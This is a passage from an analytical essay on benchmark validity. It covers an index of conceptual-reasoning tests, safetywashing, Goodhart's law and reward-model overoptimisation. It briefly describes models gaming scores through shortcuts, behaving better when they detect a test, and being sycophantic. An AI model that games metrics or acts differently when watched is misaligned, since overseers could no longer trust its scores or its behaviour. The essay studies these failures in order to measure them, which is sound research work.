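Because human ratings contain some noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgement would score roughly 85 rather than 100. They base this estimate on the agreement between experts. A model that scored well above 85 would probably have learned the raters' habits or seen their ratings.

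A score near 85 could also come partly from shortcuts. The builders warn that weak objections are disproportionately machine-written, while their own long ones are almost always strong. This matters more because models wrote 478 of the 951 objections in the 2025 version. Hiding the source from raters doesn't remove the shortcut, because a model can still recognise the style.

This cue is more valuable because of how some of the machine-written objections were chosen. The researchers had models write many objections, had their best model judges rate them, and picked from those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This is a good way to find hard items, but it fills part of the dataset with bad objections that models tend to rate highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that, before training, its model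 scored 29% of the worst machine-written objections in one test set at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the worst human-written ones. A model could therefore improve its benchmark score considerably just by learning to rate machine-written prose lower. It would then underrate good machine-written arguments, which are likely to become more common.

The published correlation may be more vulnerable to this shortcut than the ranking error, because it compares objections to different positions as well as objections to the same one. Marking down a certain style can therefore improve the correlation through objections throughout the dataset, including those that are the only objection to their position.

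The index doesn't yet include the builders' test of how well models write objections, so even a perfect score would leave that ability unknown.

### ACCoRD: consistency without an answer key

Researchers check whether a model rates "A and B" as more probable than A by asking separate instances of the model for each probability, so the model can't choose its second answer to fit its first. Other items compare preference orderings.

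Models generated close to 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only these count towards the index. Human checking matters because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for being right. For example, if the statement labelled "A and B" didn't quite imply A, a model might reasonably give it a higher probability than A.

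Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model is inconsistent on some set of questions, people can't by default trust its reasoning about them. This seems right, but the reverse doesn't follow. Consider a model that answers 0.5 to every question about probability:

- **Conjunction:** P(A) must be at least P(A and B). Since 0.5 is at least 0.5, the model passes.
- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) must be 1. Since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, it passes.
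- **Inclusion-exclusion:** P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Since 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5, it passes.
- **Three options, exactly one of which is true:** P(A) + P(B) + P(C) must be 1. The sum is 1.5, so it fails.

Only the last of these four rules exposes the constant answer. A rule about conditional probability would expose it too, because P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B given A), and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The announcement of the index gives only the conjunction rule as an example of the 18 types, so it is unclear how well a constant answer would do on the full test. Preferences can also be consistent without reflecting the options' merits. A model that always preferred whichever option came first alphabetically would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

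A developer who rewarded consistency alone might get a model whose answers were less informative, because probabilities near 0.5 create fewer large contradictions than confident ones such as 0.93 and 0.04. Training could push a model some way toward answering 0.5 every time, which is clearly not good reasoning.

To get a perfect ACCoRD score, a model would have to recognise how differently worded claims relate to each other and keep its answers consistent without seeing them together. That isn't easy on subjects such as consciousness or the long-run effects of AI. But the score wouldn't show whether the model's starting assumptions were sensible. A model that was certain that no machine could ever be conscious, or certain of the opposite, could be perfectly consistent if it drew every consequence correctly.

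Consistency may not improve steadily as models get better. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports results from PROBCT, a different test of probabilistic consistency, on which larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. A broader claim that follows from a specific fact should be at least as probable as that fact, and smaller models were more likely than larger ones to rate the broader claim higher. The paper warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse overall, since they may lose consistency under one constraint while becoming more robust in other ways. Leading models' scores on ACCoRD have risen over time, but the PROBCT results are a reason to be careful about treating any one measure of consistency as a measure of reasoning.

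### DTBench: decision theory with right answers

DTBench concerns situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, or about what somebody has predicted. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

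Some questions about this have correct answers. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what you should expect to happen given that you take it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both always yields $1,000 more, so this theory recommends taking both. Someone can answer these questions correctly without having a view about which theory is better.

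Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the benchmark's questions, and Emery Cooper checked the answers independently. Only the 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, count towards the index. Epoch AI separately records how often each model's answers to the 130 attitude questions match evidential decision theory, so researchers can track attitudes without treating a change as an improvement.

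Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right, so raw accuracy overstates a model's ability. The index sets the zero of its scale at the accuracy of random guessing. If the rescaling is linear, a model with 70% accuracy gets only half of the available points, and one with 98% accuracy gets about 97% of them.

A perfect score would show that a model can work out the answer when somebody has set up the problem and listed the options. It wouldn't show which theory the model follows when it has to act. Two models could answer all 407 questions correctly, yet one might cooperate with a copy of itself and the other might not. The score also wouldn't show whether a model would recognize such a situation if nobody described it in those terms. For work on how AI systems might avoid conflict with each other, both of these could matter more than the remaining errors on the test.

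### The combined score

Cooper and colleagues estimate the best achievable index score from the ceilings of the three tests. They expect ideal judgement to score about 85 on LMCA, and perfect answers to score 100 on ACCoRD and at or very near 100 on DTBench. The weighted average is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. LMCA has the largest weight, so if better raters or clearer texts raised its ceiling from 85 to 90, the index ceiling would rise to 94.

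As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1. That is about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. A lead of one or two points over another model could easily be due to chance.

If Opus 5 did about as well on decision theory as Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, very little of the gap can come from that test. Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly, missing about eight. This score needs a small qualification, because the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to give one. At the other end of the trend, GPT-4 refused to answer 18% of the ACCoRD items fully, so its score there is based on incomplete data.

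DTBench now adds nearly the same number of points to every leading model's score, so differences between those scores come mainly from LMCA and ACCoRD. LMCA has three times the weight of ACCoRD. The builders extrapolated from past scores to estimate that LMCA would start to saturate around August 2027, and they are very uncertain about when ACCoRD will.

The weights also determine how much a developer gains by improving on each test. Ten more points on LMCA raise the index by six, while ten more on ACCoRD raise it by two. Rather different models can therefore have the same index score. If two models score equally on DTBench, one with 75 on LMCA and 45 on ACCoRD has the same index score as one with 65 and 75. The first agrees better with experts about which arguments are good, while the second contradicts itself less. A researcher who wanted help reviewing arguments would probably prefer the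 first, but would need the separate scores to identify it.

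## Whether a higher score shows more than general progress

Suppose a new model scores ten points higher on LMCA than the model it replaces. The higher score leaves open both whether the new model really judges arguments better (validity) and whether it improved at this more than expected from its general improvement (differential progress). The answers can differ. A larger model may be better at judging arguments but have improved no more at that than at everything else. Another model may have learned to mark down machine-written prose, which would raise its LMCA score while its mathematics scores stayed the same. That would look like differential progress even though the model's judgement was no better.

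### Comparing a benchmark with general capability

A 2024 paper from the Center for AI Safety and several universities introduced a simple test of how far safety benchmarks measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried it out in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering school mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and similar skills. This gave them a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
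2. They calculated the first principal component of the table, which is the weighted combination of the columns that differs most between models. Each model's value on this combination is its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings lowers it from 100% to 90%.

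The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the capability scores. If the 12 benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in a sample of this size. This is the evidence for a general capability factor, a single dimension that explains most of the differences between models' scores.

Ren and colleagues interpreted the correlations by comparing them with two others. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with general capability at about that level is no more distinct from it than the capability benchmarks are from each other. They counted any correlation below 40% as low.

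| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by a judge model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

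Higher scores always indicate safer behaviour here, so the last row shows that the more capable models in the sample were more sycophantic. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability.

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a general capability gain as progress in safety. A company could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and report that it had made the model more honest. They also describe the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. In their view, the "truthfulness" that TruthfulQA measures is mostly accuracy under another name.

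This doesn't make TruthfulQA invalid. A model that stops repeating misconceptions does tell the truth more often, whatever caused the change. The correlation only means that we need further evidence before crediting the change to work on honesty. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark valid either, as the paper acknowledges. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would usually have a correlation near zero.

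### Two ways to score calibration

In the calibration results, whether the score measured something separate from accuracy depended on the formula. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error compares each level of confidence with how often the model is right at that level. On a broad knowledge test, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

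The Brier score is the sum of two terms. If a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, its Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the squared calibration error. The second depends only on *p*, and shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate.

- Model A is right 90% of the time and always states 80%. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.
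- Model B is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

A lower Brier score is better, so A has the better score even though only B is perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model but is misleading for comparing calibration across models.

However, removing accuracy also leaves out the second term, which measures part of what makes probabilities useful. Model B's calibration error is zero, yet its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. RMS error is better evidence of differential progress in calibration, but it covers less of what people value in a good forecaster.

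### What later studies found

These results are from 2024, and the models are several generations old, but later studies have confirmed parts of the results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, comes closest to replicating the safety results. Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what any benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests had correlations with general reasoning between −0.16 and 0.40, so they mostly measure something else. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning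 and almost none with safety. A model can fail one BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, just by losing track of who did what.

Ai2 estimated the reasoning dimension from all 16 benchmarks, including BBQ, which probably inflates BBQ's correlation a little. Ren and colleagues avoided this by leaving the safety benchmarks out of their capabilities score, and they found a similar correlation (76.8%) for the version of BBQ in which the text settles the answer. For the version in which the text leaves the answer open, the correlation was −37.3%. Two versions of the same benchmark can therefore differ in whether they track capability. All of Ai2's models were out by March 2025, so its study doesn't cover the newest ones.

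*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then used 53 models to test whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the same-group rankings were often no more similar. For safety concepts, even benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as a scoring format, sometimes agreed better than benchmarks that shared a concept. This study too found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

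The weak agreement between safety tests makes the 2024 results harder to interpret. If two tests of the same safety concept disagree, at least one may be a bad test, or they may define the concept differently, so a low correlation with capability doesn't seem like a good sign by itself. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found something similar within one benchmark, HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. One dimension couldn't explain the pattern of answers, but the analysis didn't show what the additional dimensions were.

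Correlations between benchmarks also depend heavily on the choice of models. A sample ranging from tiny to very large models will show strong correlations between almost any two skills, because the small models fail at everything. Models from one family resemble each other, so 26 models provide less evidence than 26 independent cases would. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they estimate uncertainty.

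### What agreement with other rankings shows about LMCA

When Cooper and colleagues tested their dataset in 2025, newer and larger models generally did better. The researchers had reasons to think that better models might do worse. A company might have trained its best models more aggressively to please users, and safety training might have made models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which a philosopher has to be able to do. The ranking of models also agreed with others, including those from SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, and two public leaderboards.

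They reasonably found this reassuring. People expect the ability to judge arguments to grow with general ability, so a test on which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-5 would probably be measuring noise or some quirk of style. But many other tests would pass this check, including a set of school mathematics problems. Agreement with general rankings is therefore evidence that LMCA measures some real ability, but much weaker evidence that this ability is judgement of arguments in particular.

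If LMCA scores already follow general capability, we should expect a more capable model to score higher. The closer the agreement between the two, the weaker a rise in the score is as evidence of any special effort on conceptual reasoning. A developer who cites this agreement to show that the test works therefore can't also cite an ordinary rise in the score as a sign of differential progress in conceptual reasoning.

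The trend over time has the same weakness. Cooper and colleagues' index has risen roughly linearly, but Epoch AI's index of general capability has also risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year at the frontier. The two indexes use different units, so subtracting one slope from the other would be meaningless, but general progress alone could easily have produced both trends.

The agreement has some exceptions. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, had a lower ranking error on LMCA (0.103) than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.115). In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many outside benchmarks but not on the index. The tests may therefore measure something that a general ranking misses. Some of these exceptions may be chance, since the two ranking errors each have an uncertainty of about 0.017. The announcement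 of the index gives no correlation with general capability for any of its three tests, so it is hard to say how much a separate skill could affect the scores.

### A test that general scores did not predict

*MoReBench* (2025) reports almost the opposite result for moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, each weighted from −3 to +3. A judge model decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets. In the main results, that reasoning is the "thinking" the model writes before its answer.

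The researchers compared the scores with results from Chatbot Arena, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), a mathematics competition and a coding benchmark. The correlations were between −0.245 and 0.216, and the researchers concluded that performance in mathematics, code and science doesn't predict moral reasoning.

If this is right, general improvement would not easily explain a higher score, which is good news for anyone who hopes for differential progress. But the evidence is thin. The main results cover only 14 models, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. All 14 were also strong reasoning models from the same period, and this narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. LMCA's comparison covered a wider range, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

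The length of the reasoning also affects the score. The largest model did not come first in any of the five model families with several sizes. *MoReBench* suggests that small models write out steps that large ones can take implicitly, and each written step is another chance to meet a criterion. A second version of the score corrects for this by multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 4,000 characters then gets 15, while one that scores 30 with 1,000 characters keeps its 30. The largest model came first in four of the five families on this version, so the ranking depends heavily on how one treats length. For closed models, the "thinking" was usually a summary supplied by the company.

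MoReBench has validity evidence that correlations between benchmarks can't provide. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts deliberately wrote reasoning of low, medium and high quality, and the scores of the three groups differed significantly. Other experts then wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. It scored 0.55 on average, against 0.53 for the first set, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the scores seem to depend on the quality of the reasoning rather than its conclusion, at least when people write the reasoning.

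The results for LMCA and MoReBench needn't conflict. LMCA tests whether a model can tell good objections from bad ones, while MoReBench tests whether the model's own reasoning covers what experts consider important. The two benchmarks also differ in how they are scored, which calls for caution in comparing them, given Desai and colleagues' finding about formats. Running both on the same large and varied set of models would show whether they measure related skills.

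### What reviews of validity found

Most benchmark builders don't check for this. In their review, Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of articles compared the new benchmark with others that measure something similar, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. When people define an idea differently, a developer can raise the score under one definition without raising it under another.

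Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon it targets. For example, if a reasoning test also requires background knowledge, researchers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores to account for it. On LMCA, this would mean checking whether a model understands the position text before counting a bad rating as bad judgement.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a more systematic way to do this. It uses 18 rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and applies them to 63 tasks. These ratings could show whether the difficult LMCA items need careful reasoning or mainly familiarity with the philosophical literature. Correlations between total scores can't separate the two, because larger models tend to have more of both.

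Yu and colleagues' review found further problems with safety benchmarks. Of those reviewed, 81% covered only risks the builders had defined in advance, and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. The review also describes chains of proxies, in which a refusal rate stands for safe behaviour and safe behaviour stands for less harm in the world. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm. The hopes for LMCA depend on a similar chain, from agreement with expert ratings to good judgement, then to useful research, and finally to lower risk. A correlation with general capability is relevant only to the first link.

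### Measuring a gain with general capability held fixed

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist as models improve. But a high correlation with general capability doesn't make a skill unimportant. Reading comprehension improves with general capability, and no AI could help with risk research without it. A skill may also be worth having early even if general progress would eventually produce it.

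Even if the correlation is high, it may still be possible to improve the skill separately. Height and weight are correlated among adults, yet people can lose weight without becoming shorter. The correlation across existing models reflects how developers have trained them so far, and hardly any developers had trained them on expert ratings of arguments. Even a correlation of 80% leaves about 36% of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

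These replies show that differential progress is possible. To show that it has happened, researchers would have to compare a model's score with the score its general capability predicts. They could fit a line relating LMCA scores to general capability in models whose developers paid no attention to LMCA, then measure how far a new model's score lies above it. Suppose the line predicts a score of 66 and the new model gets 70. If ordinary models' scores commonly differ from the line by 3 points, an excess of 4 points in one model is weak evidence. The same excess in ten models trained on expert ratings would be much stronger evidence.

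The general measure has to leave out LMCA and anything close to it, or part of the gain will be counted as general progress. A suitable measure can be built from public results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its index estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. But the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the distances on such a scale. A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, which changes the size of the gain beyond general progress. Comparing models with nearly equal general scores reduces this problem.

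A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of one model, only one of them trained on the expert ratings. If the trained version did better on LMCA but not on tests of general capability, general improvement couldn't explain the gain.

General capability is an imperfect comparison, because Cooper and colleagues want conceptual reasoning to arrive early relative to high-risk capabilities, and a component built from school mathematics and common sense measures those only indirectly. That component may have been a fair substitute in 2024, when Ren and colleagues tested models for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. More capable models tended to know more, so the safety scores, which counted ignorance as safe, had correlations with capability between −81% and −88%. But knowing about weapons or computer break-ins differs from being able to carry out a long attack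 or speed up AI development. An evaluation of the index as a target should therefore hold those abilities fixed too, or at least report how much they changed.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep adjusting scores for general capability once a benchmark is popular. Early work on how well image models handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer metrics with the control built in, such as RMS calibration error, and want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general capability.

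None of these controls would detect the model that had learned to mark down machine-written prose. It really would score above the line, and the excess would also appear in the experiment with two versions. Desai and colleagues' other method has the same limit. It tests whether two separate abilities predict models' answers to two benchmarks better than one shared ability does. Applied to LMCA and a mathematics test, it could show that LMCA measures something distinct, but that could be a habit of distrusting a certain style. To rule this out, researchers would need new objections whose style doesn't match their quality, such as strong ones written by models and weak ones written by people, rated by experts who had no part in the original dataset.

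## Why selecting on a score separates it from the quality

A model that learns to mark down machine-written prose is one example of a general problem. Choosing or training a model by its score favours whatever raises the score, and better judgement is only one way to raise it. The stronger the selection or training, the more the other ways can contribute to the score.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

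Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. His original 1975 version, written about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets, so when a central bank restricts one kind of money, people may use another (McIntyre, 2000). McIntyre credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the more general version of 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

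Under the general version of Goodhart's law, a score can become less informative while the quality it measures still improves. Whether the quality improves depends on what separates it from the score, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. Suppose a developer has a judge model rate objections to arguments and keeps or rewards the highest-rated ones.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is the quality plus some noise. The top-rated objection is probably good, but the judge probably also overrated it by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four variants of Goodhart's law and say nobody can avoid it, because no measure is exact.

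Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those on which people checked the score. Among objections of 50 to 300 words, the longer ones may well be better because they give more reasons. A judge that has learned to favor length might then give its highest ratings to 3,000-word objections that repeat one weak point. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares the difference between these two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

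Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone changes the thing being scored, so it can result from training a model but not from choosing between finished versions. For example, careful readers often quote the sentence they are attacking, so quotations may be a sign of a strong objection. If a developer trains a model to include quotations, its ratings will rise, but it won't read any more carefully.

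In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If an essay prize used a judge model that gave higher scores to essays with numbered premises, a contestant could raise the score of a bad argument by numbering its premises. Another example would be a model that behaved better when it detected a test.

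### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error, *S* = *Q* + *E*, and both parts follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The candidates could be objections, answers or versions of a model. For a candidate with score *s*,

expected quality = *s* × Var(*Q*) ÷ (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

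The fraction, *k*, is quality's share of the variance in scores. The part of the quality that the score doesn't predict is *Q* − *kS*. Its covariance with *S* is Var(*Q*) − *k*(Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so *Q* − *kS* averages zero at every score, and the average quality at score *s* is *ks*.

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25, the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The top score is then about 2.5 × 1.12 = 2.8, and the winner's expected quality is 0.8 × 2.8, or about 2.2. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of error.

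| Error variance | Quality's share of the variance | Winner's score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 5.6 | 1.1 |

As the error grows, the winner's score goes up and its quality goes down. Choosing by score still helps in every row, since the average candidate has a quality of 0. Choosing from more candidates helps too. With an error variance of 1, the best of 10,000 would have a score of about 5.4 and an expected quality of about 2.7.

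Selecting on a score makes it a worse measure of quality among the selected candidates. With an error variance of 1, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because their scores hardly differ while their quality still does. If every model on a leaderboard was selected on the same test, the leaderboard will be a less reliable guide to which of them is best.

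How much of the winner's score reflects quality depends on how much quality varies among the candidates, compared with the error in their scores. A hundred checkpoints from one training run may be almost equally good. With a quality variance of 0.04 and an error variance of 1, the winner's score would be about 2.6 and its expected quality only 0.1, so about 4% of the apparent gain would be real. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct for this by multiplying the score by quality's share of the total variance, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

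Expert ratings seem accurate enough for this kind of selection. Cooper and colleagues estimate that perfect judgement would correlate at about 0.85 with their ratings. In the model above, selection keeps a fraction of the possible gain equal to that correlation, so picking the best of 100 objections by expert rating would keep about 85% of the gain. But this treats all of the error as random, and one rater's personal tastes are not random.

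### When a few errors are very large

In the normal model, selecting for a high score still selects for quality because very large errors are extremely rare. When quality and error both have variance 1, the most likely combination behind a score of 10 is 5 points of quality and 5 of error. Getting all 10 points from error is about 70 billion times less likely.

Suppose instead that the error has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. For example, it might exceed any value *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². The largest error among 100 candidates will then be around 10, and among 10,000 it will be around 100, while the best quality rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. In a large pool, the winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error. Since the error is independent of quality, that candidate's quality is about average, so selecting on the score improves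 quality by almost nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. Developers often limit how far training may move a model from its original behaviour, in the hope of containing errors in the reward. If those errors have light tails, loosening the limit allows the model's true usefulness to rise indefinitely. If they have heavy tails, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward and still be no more useful than it was at the start. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future rewards may not, because heavy tails are common in the real world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail determines whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless (the weak form of the law) or actively harmful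 (the strong form).

Ratings of arguments usually run from 0 to 1, which limits the size of any single error, but most of the highest ratings can still be mistakes. Suppose one objection in 1,000 deserves a rating of 0.95, and one in 100 is a weak objection that the judge mistakenly rates 0.95. About ten in every eleven objections with that rating are then weak. Generating more objections doesn't help, because it produces more of both kinds in the same proportion.

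### How effort divides between skill and shortcuts

So far the candidates have been fixed, but a developer can also choose what to improve in a model, and the score affects that choice. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how employees divide their effort between several tasks when their pay depends only on results the employer can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect what the tests leave out.

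Suppose a developer can gain points on a benchmark through real skill or through a shortcut. Both get harder as the easy gains run out, so the effort required grows quadratically. Gaining *a* points through skill takes 3*a*² units of effort, and gaining *b* points through the shortcut takes *b*². The shortcut therefore takes a third as much effort for the same number of points.

Suppose that gaining *a* points through skill takes 3*a*² units of effort, and gaining *b* points through a shortcut takes *b*². A developer reaches a given total with the least effort when the marginal effort is the same for both. The marginal efforts are 6*a* and 2*b*, so *b* = 3*a*, and a quarter of the gain comes from real improvement in skill. For a gain of four points, the developer would get one from skill and three from the shortcut, which takes 3 + 9 = 12 units. Using only the shortcut would take 16, and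 using only skill would take 48. So even a developer who cares only about the score will improve the skill a little.

If the shortcut is harmless, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If each point gained through the shortcut also lowers quality, quality can fall overall. In this example, that happens when each such point removes more than a third of a point of quality. Teaching a model to write longer objections might have this effect by making the good ones harder to follow.

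Reinforcement learning can also separate the score from the quality of reasoning without anyone intending it, because it rewards a high score however the model gets it. Training tends to find small changes to the model before larger ones that earn the same score, so how easily it finds a shortcut depends largely on how much the model has to change to use it.

### The reward-model experiments of 2022

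In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimisation against a proxy continues. They did the work at OpenAI with models that are small by today's standards, but later studies still build on it.

Getting people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

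They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning with the proxy's score as the reward. To describe how far the answers had moved from the model's original behaviour, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

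- Best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. A larger *α* means a faster gain at first, and a larger *β* means that errors in the proxy cancel the gain sooner. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) for reinforcement learning. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, for instance, best-of-*n* would do best at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers. At *d* = 4 the gain would be gone, and beyond that the chosen answers would be worse than unselected ones.

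The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it still worked well. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. This threshold probably doesn't apply to current models, since *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a clear improvement from a few hundred expert ratings.

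One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado and had a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole. The gold model, which was only a stand-in for human judgement, scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions were erratic, and the smooth curves appeared only in averages across questions.

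Normally distributed noise can't explain these curves, because it would let the gold score keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They associate regressional Goodhart with the first part of the curve, where the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and they caution that the formulas may fail for models that are.

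### What later work has changed

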